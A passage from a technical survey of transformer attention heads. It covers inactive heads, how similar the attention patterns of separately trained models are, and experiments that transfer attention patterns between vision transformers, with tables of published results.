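For this reason, researchers who want to find heads that do nothing need to look at more than the attention pattern. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared twelve ways of scoring heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They started from six measures:

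- the average weight on the first token
- how concentrated the attention is on a few tokens
- the length of the first token's value vector
- the average length of all value vectors
- the length of the head's output at the last token
- the average length of its output over all tokens

They used each measure both raw and relative to the average for the head's layer, which makes twelve scores. For every input, they set the output of all heads whose score was beyond a threshold to zero and recorded the model's answer. The benchmark was MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The table gives the largest percentage of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original model's.

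| Model | Chosen by weight on the first token | Chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56 | 17.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.01 | 10.97 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.42 | 8.34 |
| OLMo-2-7B-DPO | 2.14 | 20.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.13 | 5.76 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04 | 9.88 |
| Average of all 14 | 4.61 | 12.18 |

The average length of a head's output vector, relative to the layer, was the best score in eight models. The 12.18% is slightly inflated because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the best score for each model using results from the same benchmark. Some heads may also be inactive on MMLU but active on other tasks.

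Part of the gap between the columns comes from the OLMo models, which seem to make little use of the first token. In one of them, a head could rank among the top 15% on MMLU questions by giving the first token an average weight of only 7.7%, which hardly makes it a sink. Without the four OLMo models, the averages are 5.9% and 10.3%, so the gap narrows but remains.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to the first-token score, reporting that removing the highest-scoring heads consistently had little effect, especially in deeper layers. That study plots the effect of removing each head separately, whereas Sandoval-Segura and colleagues zeroed many at once, which can do more harm than one would expect from the separate effects.

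An inactive head also differs from a fixed-pattern head that does useful work. For example, one head might always put 95% of its attention on a first token with value vector (0, 0) and 5% on another with value vector (2, 2), so its output is only (0.1, 0.1). A second head might always put all its attention on the previous token and receive its value vector, (2, 2), in full. A template can reproduce both patterns, but deleting the second head removes information that later layers may need. Conversely, a head's pattern can change with every text and still have almost no effect because all its value vectors are tiny.

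A head can be inactive on some inputs and active on others. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the heads afresh for each input, so their 12% isn't a fixed set that could be deleted from the model. They also cite an earlier experiment on Llama-2-7B in which the effect of zeroing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. The census also suggests that inactivity varies with the input. The median head in Mistral-7B puts at least 90% of its attention on sinks for 3.8% of tokens, and a quarter of the heads do so for more than 22.6%.

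### One function in several heads, several functions in one

Calculating these percentages assumes that a head is a sensible unit to count, which researchers at Anthropic have questioned. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues presented preliminary evidence that models spread single functions over several heads. They trained a separate network to reproduce one layer of an 18-layer transformer using 100,000 features, each of which moves one kind of information. Each feature had its own attention pattern, a weighted combination of the patterns of the layer's heads.

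When each feature could use only one head's pattern, reaching the same error usually took two to four times as many features active at once. These features also linked seemingly unrelated tokens more often. In another test, describing the heads in two layers jointly took about half as many active features as describing them separately, which suggests that functions can extend across layers too.

This evidence is indirect because a feature that can combine several patterns is more flexible than one tied to a single head, so it might fit better even if every function had its own head. Jermyn and colleagues called the comparison a moderate reason to believe in shared functions. A year later, Luger and colleagues wrote that they still suspected such sharing but had no confirmed example in a real language model.

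There is more direct evidence that one head can have several functions. Luger and colleagues found that the line-width head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for its three behaviours, so the head's internal computations seem to differ between them too.

Either arrangement would change the percentage of heads that count as fixed-pattern without changing what the model does. A layer of four heads might use the previous-token template for half of its work and lookup for the other half. If two heads specialise in each job, 50% are fixed-pattern heads. If all four heads do some of both, none are, although half of the routing still follows a template. If three heads share one function, replacing all three destroys it but replacing any one may do little harm, so the percentage depends on whether an experimenter tests heads singly or in groups.

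A better count would need units that each have one function. Luger and colleagues suggest starting with the line-width head, by finding weights for three heads that each perform one of its behaviours and checking that together they reproduce its output. Other heads would be harder to divide. One in Claude Haiku 3.5 selects the right answer to multiple-choice questions and also helps the model repeat relevant material in classification tasks and dialogue. The internal features involved differ between tasks, but the head always matches material marked as relevant with a place where the model is about to use it. Luger and colleagues lean towards calling this a single function, but are not fully convinced.

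## Whether separately trained models learn the same attention patterns

The types of program that Hayes and colleagues found in four models are too broad to show how similar the models' heads are. Seeing that requires comparing the heads of two models directly, which works for their attention patterns but not for their weights.

### Rotating a model without changing what it does

The individual numbers in a residual stream have no fixed meaning. Take a trained model and multiply the vector of every token by the same rotation matrix R, so that X becomes XR. A rotation changes neither the lengths of vectors nor the angles between them, and multiplying R by its transpose Rᵀ gives the identity matrix. The weights can then be adjusted to match. *ARO* (2026) gives the rule for the whole model: every matrix that reads from the stream absorbs an Rᵀ, and every matrix that writes to it absorbs an R.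 The new query weights are RᵀW_Q, and the rotated model's queries are

(XR)(RᵀW_Q) = XW_Q

which are exactly the old queries. The same goes for the keys and values, so every attention pattern stays as it was, as *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves step by step. The output weights become W_O R, so the head writes a rotated result into a rotated stream. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a feed-forward layer behaves in the same way, because the rotation cancels before the non-linear step and returns at the output. The final matrix also reads from the stream, so the model's predictions don't change either.

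In this example, a model represents each token as a vector of two numbers, and a quarter turn rotates each vector from (a, b) to (−b, a). Before the rotation, a token's query is its first number and its key is its second. The feed-forward layer adds the first number to the second if the first is positive, and otherwise adds nothing. The example leaves out the head's output.

| | Original model | Rotated stream, rotated weights | Rotated stream, original weights |
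|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier token | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| Later token | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Attention score (query × key) | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Feed-forward layer reads | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Feed-forward layer adds | (0, 3) | (−3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Later token afterwards | (3, 3) | (−3, 3) | (0, 3) |

The first two models differ only by the quarter turn. In the last column, the original feed-forward layer reads the wrong coordinate and misses the 3. It can also add 3 to a token it should leave unchanged, because the turn takes the vector (0, −3) to (3, 0).

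An attention pattern from the original model would work unchanged in the rotated one, so researchers can compare or copy patterns directly if both models split the text into the same tokens. Weights can't be exchanged until someone has found the rotation, which makes it harder to merge the weights of two models.

Normalisation, the rescaling of each vector before it enters a layer, complicates the argument. RMSNorm, which many recent models use, divides a vector by a multiple of its length, and rotation doesn't change length. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the vector's numbers from each of them, and the result depends on whether the rotation comes before or after this subtraction. For the vector (3, 0), subtracting first gives (1.5, −1.5), which the quarter turn takes to (1.5, 1.5). Rotating first gives (0, 3), which the subtraction turns into (−1.5, 1.5). *Generalized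 Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) avoids this problem by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, which leaves an RMSNorm. Learned scaling factors have to move into the weights too.

Real models do seem to end up with differently rotated residual streams. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, trained from different random starting weights. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations as combinations of learned features, on one copy and applied it to another. Its reconstructions were worse than using the average activation every time. After a single rotation was fitted between the two copies, the autoencoder explained a share of variance within 0.025 of what it explained on the original copy. The fitted rotations were as far from the identity as random ones would be. This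 is a preprint by an independent researcher about very small models. It also concerns the residual stream, which is a sum, so two copies could reach similar sums through different heads.

### Matching heads that have no order

A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so exchanging two heads along with all their weights changes nothing. Head 3 in one copy of a model has no reason to correspond to head 3 in another, and researchers must match heads by their patterns. Suppose a layer has two heads, and their similarities to the heads of a second copy are as follows:

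| | Head X | Head Y |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Head 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If we match each head to the one most similar to it, heads 1 and 2 both match X, and the average similarity is 0.85. If every head must have a different partner, the best arrangement pairs 1 with X and 2 with Y, for an average of 0.65. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best arrangement without trying every possibility. The first method can give a higher average because it lets several heads match the same one.

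Kao and Lee (2021), in *Is BERT a Cross-Disciplinary Knowledge Learner?*, made an early comparison of attention patterns in BERT and PLUS, a similar model trained on proteins. They ran both on protein sequences, giving BERT an arbitrary word piece for each amino acid. Within each layer, they paired heads one-to-one to minimise the L1 distance between their patterns (the sum of the absolute differences between entries). In almost all layers, BERT's patterns were further from those of PLUS than from those of a model with random weights.

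The distance measure favours random models, so this result does not show that the trained models have nothing in common. A model like BERT starts with small random weights, so its attention scores are all close together and it spreads attention almost evenly. Suppose one trained head divides its attention evenly among a quarter of the tokens and another does the same with a different quarter. For each row of their patterns, the L1 distance between them is 2, the maximum, while each is only 1.5 from an even spread. The two trained heads are therefore further from each other than from an untrained head.

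Kao and Lee also compared the models' last-layer vectors, using a measure that allows for different encodings. On three protein tasks, the similarity between BERT and PLUS was 0.73, 0.63 and 0.50, compared with 0.60, 0.55 and 0.36 between BERT and the random model. But BERT had not been trained on proteins, so these comparisons don't show how similar two models trained on text would be.

### Fifty copies of the same model

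Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tested whether separately trained models learn the same attention patterns. They used 24 model designs, with two, four or eight layers, eight or sixteen heads per layer, feed-forward layers or none, and one of two training algorithms. They trained 50 models of each design and five GPT-2-small models with each algorithm, for a total of 1,210. Models of the same design were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seed.

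They calculated how stable a head is across copies in four steps:

1. Run two copies on 100 prompts and record every head's pattern.
2. Compare a head's pattern A with each pattern B from the same layer of the other copy by cosine similarity, Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / (√Σ Aᵢⱼ² √Σ Bᵢⱼ²). Like IoU, this runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical patterns.
3. Average over the prompts and keep the best match.
4. Repeat with every other copy and average the results.

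In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. In all the eight- and twelve-layer models, the least stable layer was 40–80% of the way through, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. When Bali and colleagues let heads match across layers, most still matched a head at the same depth in another copy, but middle-layer heads often matched one in a neighbouring layer. This raised the stability scores only slightly.

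A stability of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the routing is the same. Consider a head that always attends to the first token and one that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can see. On a prompt of n tokens, their cosine similarity is

√((1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n)

which is 0.68 for five tokens, 0.42 for 20 and 0.30 for 50. Quite different heads can therefore get a fairly high score, especially on short prompts. Bali and colleagues report that stability fell sharply as they lengthened their prompts from five to 50 tokens, and some of that fall would happen with any pair of unlike heads.

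The high scores in the early layers may also be partly due to similarity among the heads in each layer. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resemble others in their own layer, while middle-layer heads are the most distinctive. If all eight heads in a layer have nearly the same pattern, any of them will match well. A distinctive head has a good match only if the other copy has learned the same pattern. The middle layers are therefore the better test, and the copies agree only partly there.

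Bali and colleagues also deleted heads one at a time. In deeper layers, deleting unstable heads tended to raise perplexity more than deleting the others. They describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, and each is based on only 8 to 16 heads in one copy. Sink heads might explain the tendency. Their patterns are easy to match, and deleting them usually does little harm, so a layer with several of them would show the same correlation even if instability were unrelated to importance.

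One of the two training algorithms, AdamW, includes weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every update. Weight decay clearly raised stability in the eight- and twelve-layer models and in all models without feed-forward layers, while perplexity hardly changed. The gains were small in two- and four-layer models with feed-forward layers. Layers with larger query weights were generally less stable, and the correlation between query weight size and stability ranged from −0.03 to −0.96 in models with at least four layers. Bali and colleagues therefore suggest that weight decay helps by limiting the growth of the weights.

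Alternatively, weight decay could raise the stability score just by making attention more diffuse, without making the copies' routing more alike. Smaller query weights produce smaller scores and therefore more diffuse patterns. Two diffuse patterns look alike even if they favour different tokens, whereas two sharp patterns that point to different tokens have a similarity near zero.

The copies' residual streams were more similar to each other than their heads were, according to a measure that ignores rotations. The size of this difference means little because the similarity of the streams and the heads was measured on different scales, but the difference is consistent with McCann's results.

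### Combining the attention of all layers

Single heads are hard to compare between models of different designs, which may have different numbers of heads and layers. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, therefore combined all of a model's heads. They began with attention rollout, an older method for estimating how much information from each token reaches each other token by the end of a model. For every layer, it averages the patterns of all heads into one table A and adds the identity matrix I, which represents the information that stays in place in the residual stream. It then multiplies the layers' tables together. For two layers, this gives

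(A₂ + I)(A₁ + I) = I + (A₁ + A₂) + A₂A₁

The term I represents information that stays at its original token, A₁ + A₂ represents information that moves in only one layer, and A₂A₁ represents information that moves in both layers. If every head follows the previous-token template on "Dogs chase cats", A₁ + A₂ carries information from "chase" to "cats", while A₂A₁ carries information from "Dogs" to "cats" through "chase".

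Liang and colleagues separate these terms, which they call orders, because sinks dominate the complete rollout, which looks nearly the same for every text. First-order attention is the average of all the layers' tables. Second-order attention is the average over every pair of layers, and third-order attention is the average over every set of three. A model with 28 layers has 378 pairs and 3,276 sets of three. These tables include only routing, since the calculation leaves out the value and output weights and the feed-forward layers.

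To test whether different models produce similar tables, Liang and colleagues turned each model's tables for the first 50 words of each of 1,000 texts into images of the same size. They trained an image classifier on images from four models to recognise which text each image came from, then tested it on images from a model in a different family. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent on film reviews. Guessing would give 0.1%.

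| Model tested | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 80.0 | 70.6 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 79.5 | 65.0 | 57.3 |
| Gemma2-2B | 84.0 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Gemma2-9B | 84.1 | 73.0 | 68.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.0 | 91.5 | 89.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.2 | 92.6 | 88.3 |

In a simpler test without a classifier, Liang and colleagues took a first-order image from one model and searched another model's 1,000 images for the most similar one. The closest match came from the same text 83–96% of the time among Qwen2-1.5B, Gemma2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, and 52–92% of the time among the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

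The similarity depends on training. In another version of the classifier test, Liang and colleagues gave the four source models random weights or shuffled their layers, and accuracy fell below 2%. The shuffled models are a particularly useful control because their heads are unchanged but receive the wrong input.

### An adapter that reads only attention

If two models' tables are similar enough, a program trained on one model's tables should also work on the other's. Liang and colleagues trained such a program, which they call an adapter, on first- and second-order tables. The adapter's input contains only routing, without the words of the sentence or the model's internal vectors. It can therefore be attached to a second model without further training, even if that model's residual stream uses a different encoding.

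The table shows the results when Liang and colleagues trained adapters on Llama-3.2-3B's attention and used them with other models. One task was to classify the relation between two marked items in a sentence, and the other was to find and label names. Relations are scored by accuracy and names by F1, which combines missed and false detections, both in per cent. "Prompt" means they simply asked the model for the answer, and "own" means an adapter trained on that model's own attention.

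| Model | Relations: prompt | Relations: Llama adapter | Relations: own | Names: prompt | Names: Llama adapter | Names: own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.99 | 33.03 | 33.43 | 22.12 | 45.24 | 51.68 |
| Gemma2-2B | 5.01 | 33.49 | 34.73 | 1.45 | 24.79 | 54.53 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.69 | 30.49 | 34.90 | 5.35 | 27.48 | 53.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 8.58 | 22.35 | 31.48 | 28.21 | 21.79 | 54.85 |
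| Gemma2-9B | 18.22 | 22.19 | 26.28 | 53.82 | 14.05 | 55.36 |

The gains over prompting that Liang and colleagues emphasise are weak evidence of similarity, because the adapter learned from thousands of labelled sentences and the prompted model had none. Comparing the transferred adapter with a model's own adapter is more informative. For relations, the Llama adapter lost little on Gemma2-2B and somewhat more on the Qwen models. For names, it lost about half its score or more outside the Llama family, which contradicts Liang and colleagues' statement that transfer causes only insignificant degradation. At least 11 of the 30 transfers between these language models did worse than prompting on names.

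The work's best-known figure also appears to be wrong. According to the introduction, an adapter transferred from the Llama model raised Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy on relations from 7.69% to 34.90%. In the full results, the transferred adapter reached 30.49%, and 34.90% is the score of Qwen2-1.5B's own adapter.

In a third task, the adapter had to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. The Llama adapter was right for 41–57% of words when applied to the five other models, compared with 61–65% for their own adapters. Shared routing therefore contains much information about grammar. The experiment doesn't show that one model could run on another's patterns, because the adapter reads the tables without changing the model's routing.

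### How much comes from sinks and nearness

Two models could have similar attention patterns just because both attend to the first token and to nearby ones. Bali and colleagues' scores include this attention, so they can't distinguish shared lookups from shared attention sinks.

The classifier result is harder to explain by a sink on the first token or a band of nearby attention, because these look much the same in every text and can't help tell 1,000 texts apart. Liang and colleagues also removed the strongest sinks by zeroing any weight more than three standard deviations above its row's average. The patterns the models share must therefore depend on the text. They could still be simple patterns, such as attention to commas or repeated words, that a short program could reproduce.

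The distance between words may have helped the adapter more than the classifier. A word often depends grammatically on its neighbour, so an adapter could get part of its score from distance alone. Training an adapter on one constant table as a control would show how large that part is.

In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) studied 67 models from 38 families, with 0.27 to 117 billion parameters, on 850 documents. For each token, they calculated how much attention it receives, averaged over the tokens that might attend to it and summed over all heads. They weighted each head's attention by the length of the vector it would write from that token, which gives sinks with tiny value vectors less influence. They then subtracted the average for each part of the document to remove the effect of position directly.

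A model's rank correlation with the consensus of the other models averaged 0.87 on the same document and 0.02 when the consensus came from a different document. Ignoring punctuation and spaces raised the agreement slightly, so commas and line breaks don't account for it. Models thus agree on which tokens receive more attention, well beyond what sinks and position explain. But the scores don't show where the attention comes from. Two models can have the same score for "Paris" even if it receives attention from "France" in one and from "capital" in the other.

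### Kinds of head, single heads and the whole model's flow

Some simple kinds of attention head recur reliably across separately trained models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous token tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps in different copies of small Pythia models, and even in models of different sizes. Their positions in the network varied considerably between copies and even more between models. One can therefore expect to find a previous-token head in a new model, but not know its position in advance.

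The evidence is weaker for individual heads. Many early heads have close counterparts in other copies of the same model, but the more distinctive middle-layer heads have only partial ones. Bali and colleagues didn't compare heads across architectures. Maiorca and colleagues compared how models divide their weighted attention among ten bands of depth. This profile correlated at 0.99 between two halves of the documents within one model, but at only 0.37 between models with different architectures. The result gives no reason to expect heads in different architectures to correspond one to one, though the profile measures how much the heads at each depth contribute, not what they attend to.

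The similarity is best established for the whole model's flow, meaning which tokens influence the result across all heads and layers combined. Maiorca and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require similar heads. They prove that if two sufficiently smooth models make nearly the same predictions, even when the input changes slightly, then each input token must have a similar influence on both models' outputs. The proof also assumes that each prediction depends on the token just before it and that influence fades with distance. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the attention that tokens received had an average rank correlation of 0.635 with their measured influence, so attention follows influence only approximately.

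They found much the same influence in Mamba and RWKV-4, language models that have no attention heads. This influence agreed with the attention of the 67 transformers about as well as a transformer's own influence did. Two models can therefore agree closely on which tokens matter even if one has no attention patterns to copy.

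## Copying a vision model's attention patterns into a new model

Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether one model can use another's attention patterns. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, they installed one image-classification model's patterns in another and measured how well the receiving model worked. They claim that, on a standard benchmark, a new model can get the full benefit of pretraining from a pretrained model's attention patterns, without any of its weights. (They are a different group from Li, Tai and colleagues, who froze heads during training.)

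### From image to tokens

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. In *attention-transfer*, the code released with the paper, the large model uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A trained matrix turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The model puts an extra token, the class token, in front of the patches and adds a position vector to each token.

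The 197 tokens then pass through the same kind of layers as in a language model, but without a mask, so every patch can attend to every other. At the end, the model converts either the class token's vector or the average of the patch vectors into a score for each category.

The large model, ViT-L, has 24 layers of 16 heads, so it computes 384 attention patterns for each image, with about 15 million attention weights in total.

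Li and colleagues used a ViT-L teacher pretrained by masked autoencoding (MAE), which hides patches of an image and trains the model to reconstruct them, without labels. Such a model is usually then fine-tuned by training all its weights further on labelled images. On ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the fine-tuned model classified 85.7% of test images correctly, compared with 83.0% for a model of the same design trained from random weights.

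### Pattern copying and attention distillation

In pattern copying, each training step works as follows:

1. The teacher, whose weights never change, processes an image and computes its 384 patterns.
2. The student processes the same image, but each of its heads uses the pattern of the corresponding teacher head.
3. Training compares the student's answer with the correct label and updates the student's weights.

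A student head's output is A V W_O, where the attention pattern A comes from the teacher, and the values V and output weights W_O are the student's own. All the student's weights start out random, so it has to learn its value and output weights, its feed-forward layers and its pixel embedding matrix. Nobody needs to find a rotation between the two residual streams or match up the heads, because the student learns its own encoding to fit the teacher's patterns. But using the student requires running the teacher on every image too, so Li and colleagues regard pattern copying mainly as a scientific probe.

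In attention distillation, the student computes its own patterns, and training pushes them towards the teacher's. The quantity that training minimises is

L = L_task + λ L_dist

where L_task measures errors in classification, L_dist measures how far the student's patterns are from the teacher's, and λ sets the balance between them. L_dist is a cross-entropy. If a token gives the other tokens weights t₁, t₂, … in the teacher and s₁, s₂, … in the student, its contribution is

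−(t₁ ln s₁ + t₂ ln s₂ + …)

Suppose the teacher's weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A student that spreads its attention evenly has a cross-entropy of 1.10, and one with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 has 2.09. A student that matches the teacher exactly has 0.64, the lowest possible value for these teacher weights. The difference between a student's cross-entropy and this minimum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of weights. After training, the student works without the teacher.

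### Results on ImageNet

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 83.0 |
| Patterns copied from the pretrained teacher | 85.1 |
| Patterns copied from the fine-tuned teacher | 85.6 |
| Attention distilled from the pretrained teacher | 85.7 |
| All weights fine-tuned | 85.7 |
| Distilled and fine-tuned models combined | 86.3 |

Fine-tuning gains 2.7 points over training from scratch, and pattern copying gains 2.1. Copying therefore closes 77.8% of the gap (2.1 / 2.7), and distillation closes all of it.

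Small differences in this table mean little, because two models that Li and colleagues later fine-tuned from one new pretrained teacher scored 85.8% and 86.0%. How closely distillation matched fine-tuning also depended on λ. Accuracy was 84.7% with λ = 0.3, 85.3% with λ = 1 and 85.7% with λ = 3. Their other distillation experiments generally used λ = 1, which closes 85% of the gap here.

The 83.0% for training from scratch must come from a different training recipe than the one used in the copying experiments, since a student that received no patterns there reached only 76.1%. The patterns added 9.0 points over that student. The 77.8% is a stricter measure because its baseline is a better-trained model.

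The patterns have to come from a trained model. When Li and colleagues used a teacher with random weights, which attends almost evenly to the whole image, accuracy fell to 72.7% with copying and 76.3% with distillation.

### Copying some of the layers or heads

Li and colleagues also copied patterns in only some layers and let the student learn its own attention in the rest. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

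| Layers copied | Starting from the first layer | Starting from the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.1 | 76.1 |
| 3 | 80.5 | 81.9 |
| 6 | 81.2 | 83.6 |
| 9 | 82.1 | 84.4 |
| 12 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| 15 | 84.4 | 84.9 |
| 18 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| 21 | 85.0 | 85.1 |
| 24 | 85.1 | 85.1 |

When fewer than 24 layers are copied, copying the last layers' attention patterns helps more than copying the same number from the first layers, and copying the last nine helps as much as copying the first fifteen. Li and colleagues conclude that a student can learn good low-level features by itself if it is shown how to combine them later. But the teacher has to run its first 21 layers, including their feed-forward parts, to compute the pattern in layer 22, so a student that receives only the last three layers' patterns still benefits from the earlier layers' computation.

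Distillation gave a slightly different result. With λ = 1, accuracy was 85.3% when the student matched the teacher's first 18 layers, 85.5% for the first 21 and 85.1% for all 24. Li and colleagues suggest that the attention patterns in the teacher's last layers suit reconstruction better than classification, though the differences are small. Their best distilled student matched only the first 18 layers.

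They also tried copying only some of the heads in each layer. Accuracy was 77.2% with four of the 16 heads, 81.2% with eight, 84.8% with twelve and 85.1% with all 16, so twelve heads provide nearly all of the gain. They took the first heads in each layer, which is an arbitrary choice because heads have no meaningful order. Picking the most useful heads might achieve the same accuracy with fewer.

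Copying complete layers seems to help more than copying the same number of heads scattered through the model. Copying four heads in each of 24 layers, or 96 heads in total, added only 1.1 points. Copying the first six layers, which also have 96 heads, added 5.1 points, and copying the last six added 7.5. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the layer experiments used a different optimiser setting to keep training stable.

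### Queries without keys

An experimenter can also copy only the teacher's queries. The student then computes its own keys and combines them with the teacher's queries into an attention pattern. Li and colleagues tried this with queries, keys and values.

| Copied from the teacher | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Queries | 85.6 |
| Keys | 84.4 |
| Values | 84.4 |
| Queries and keys (the same as copying the pattern) | 85.1 |

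Copying only the queries gave 85.6% accuracy, slightly better than copying the complete patterns. Li and colleagues think this is because the student could depart from the teacher's patterns where others suited classification better. Copying patterns from the fine-tuned teacher, which had already adapted them to classification, also gave 85.6%.

Their measurements of the attention patterns support this only in part. The student with copied queries had patterns only somewhat similar to the pretrained teacher's. The student with copied keys stayed closer to the teacher and was less accurate, so a closer match doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. But the query student's patterns didn't resemble the fine-tuned teacher's much either, so it can't simply have found the same improvements as fine-tuning. Li and colleagues point out that similarity scores can mislead, because two heads that attend to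 the top and bottom halves of an image can together produce the same output as two that attend to the left and right halves.

Looser guidance sometimes gives worse results. Distilling only the queries gave 81.3%, compared with 85.7% from distilling the attention patterns. Li and colleagues suspect that useful keys are hard to learn while the student model's queries are still changing.

A distilled student also appears to stay very close to its teacher's attention patterns. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, trained small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet categories. The average divergence from the teacher's patterns was 0.017 in distilled students and 1.65 in fine-tuned models, even though the fine-tuned models had started with the teacher's weights. Li and colleagues also found a close match through layer 18, the last layer they distilled. Most of their student's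 freedom to differ from the teacher was probably in its last six layers, which were not distilled.

The fine-tuned models in Ponnock's experiments were slightly more accurate than the distilled ones, even after the distilled models had trained for longer. A model can therefore perform well with attention patterns very different from the teacher's, at least if it starts from the teacher's weights.

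The result for values complicates the claim that the benefit of pretraining lies in routing. A student given the teacher's values gets its content but has to learn its own attention patterns. It still scored 84.4%, which closes about half of the gap. The teacher's content is evidently useful too, though slightly less so than its routing.

### Does the student relearn the teacher's features?

A student that receives millions of numbers about every image might use them to rebuild the teacher's internal vectors. It would then have the teacher's features, and the experiment would provide little evidence about routing. Li and colleagues tested whether this happened in two main ways.

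They first compared the students' internal vectors with the fine-tuned model's, layer by layer, using centered kernel alignment. This measure runs from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical representations) and ignores rotations of the residual stream. The copying student and the distilled student were both about as dissimilar to the fine-tuned model as a model trained from scratch was. The measure can miss similarity when two models store the same information in forms that differ by more than a rotation or rescaling.

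They also compared the models' answers by pairing each model with the fine-tuned one and averaging the probabilities the two gave to each category for every image. Averaging usually improves accuracy more when the two models make different mistakes.

| Combined with a fine-tuned model | Accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy of the pair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained from scratch | 83.0 | 85.7 |
| Student with copied patterns | 85.1 | 86.2 |
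| Distilled student | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| Second fine-tuned model | 85.8 and 86.0 | 86.2 |

The last row uses the two newer fine-tuned models because someone had accidentally deleted the original teacher. Combining those two gained 0.2 points over the better one, while combining the distilled student with the original fine-tuned model gained 0.6 over either one alone. The student's mistakes therefore seem to overlap less with a fine-tuned model's than another fine-tuned model's do, as one would expect if the student had learned different features. However, the gains are small, and the two newer models shared pretrained weights, which makes them unusually alike.

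Li and colleagues also tried transferring the features themselves by training a student to match the teacher's residual stream. This student reached 81.3%, below the 83.0% for training from scratch. Another version of the paper gives 79.7% for training from scratch in this comparison, which would mean that matching the features helped slightly. In both versions, feature matching did far worse than attention distillation. Pretrained features may still be useful, because a student forced to match them can't adapt them to classification. Fine-tuning starts with the same features but can change them, and Li and colleagues found that it changes the later layers considerably.

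### Other teachers and model sizes

Distillation fully matched fine-tuning only for ViT-L with an MAE teacher. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent for five other combinations. The last column, calculated from these scores, shows how much of the gap between training from scratch and fine-tuning distillation closed. ViT-B is smaller than ViT-L, and ViT-H is larger. MoCo-v3, FLIP and DINO are other pretraining methods, and FLIP learns from images paired with text.

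| Student and teacher | From scratch | Fine-tuned | Patterns copied | Distilled | Gap closed by distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, MAE | 82.5 | 83.6 | 82.0 | 83.4 | 82% |
| ViT-H, MAE | 83.0 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 86.3 | 85% |
| ViT-L, FLIP | 83.0 | 87.4 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 70% |
| ViT-L, MoCo-v3 | 83.0 | 84.0 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 30% |
| ViT-B, DINO | 82.5 | 83.2 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 43% |

In Li and colleagues' results, pattern copying did worse than training from scratch when the pretraining method was MoCo-v3 or DINO, and also when it was MAE in the smaller model, although they write that copying achieves most of the benefit for every pretraining method. The copying recipe may be part of the reason, because it also works poorly when no patterns are copied. Copying did well where pretraining brought a large gain, as with FLIP and in the largest model. In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally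 Effective for Vision Transformers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) later found four families of teachers for which both copying and distillation did worse than no transfer.

### Different images and a different task

Transfer also works less well when the teacher and student are trained on different images. A model pretrained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, reached 85.2% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, only half a point less than a model pretrained on ImageNet. Copying the COCO model's attention patterns into a new model gave 83.1%, hardly better than training from scratch.

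The next table covers the opposite case, where Li and colleagues used a teacher pretrained on ImageNet and trained the student on iNaturalist, a dataset of photographs of plant and animal species. It also gives results for models trained on ImageNet and tested on four unusual sets of images, and for object detection on COCO. The detection scores are average precision, not accuracy, and come from ViT-B with a teacher pretrained on COCO.

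| Test | From scratch | Fine-tuned | Patterns copied | Distilled | Gap closed by distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist 2017 | 49.7 | 75.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 75% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 64.3 | 79.9 | 71.8 | 74.1 | 63% |
| iNaturalist 2019 | 66.2 | 83.8 | 77.9 | 80.0 | 78% |
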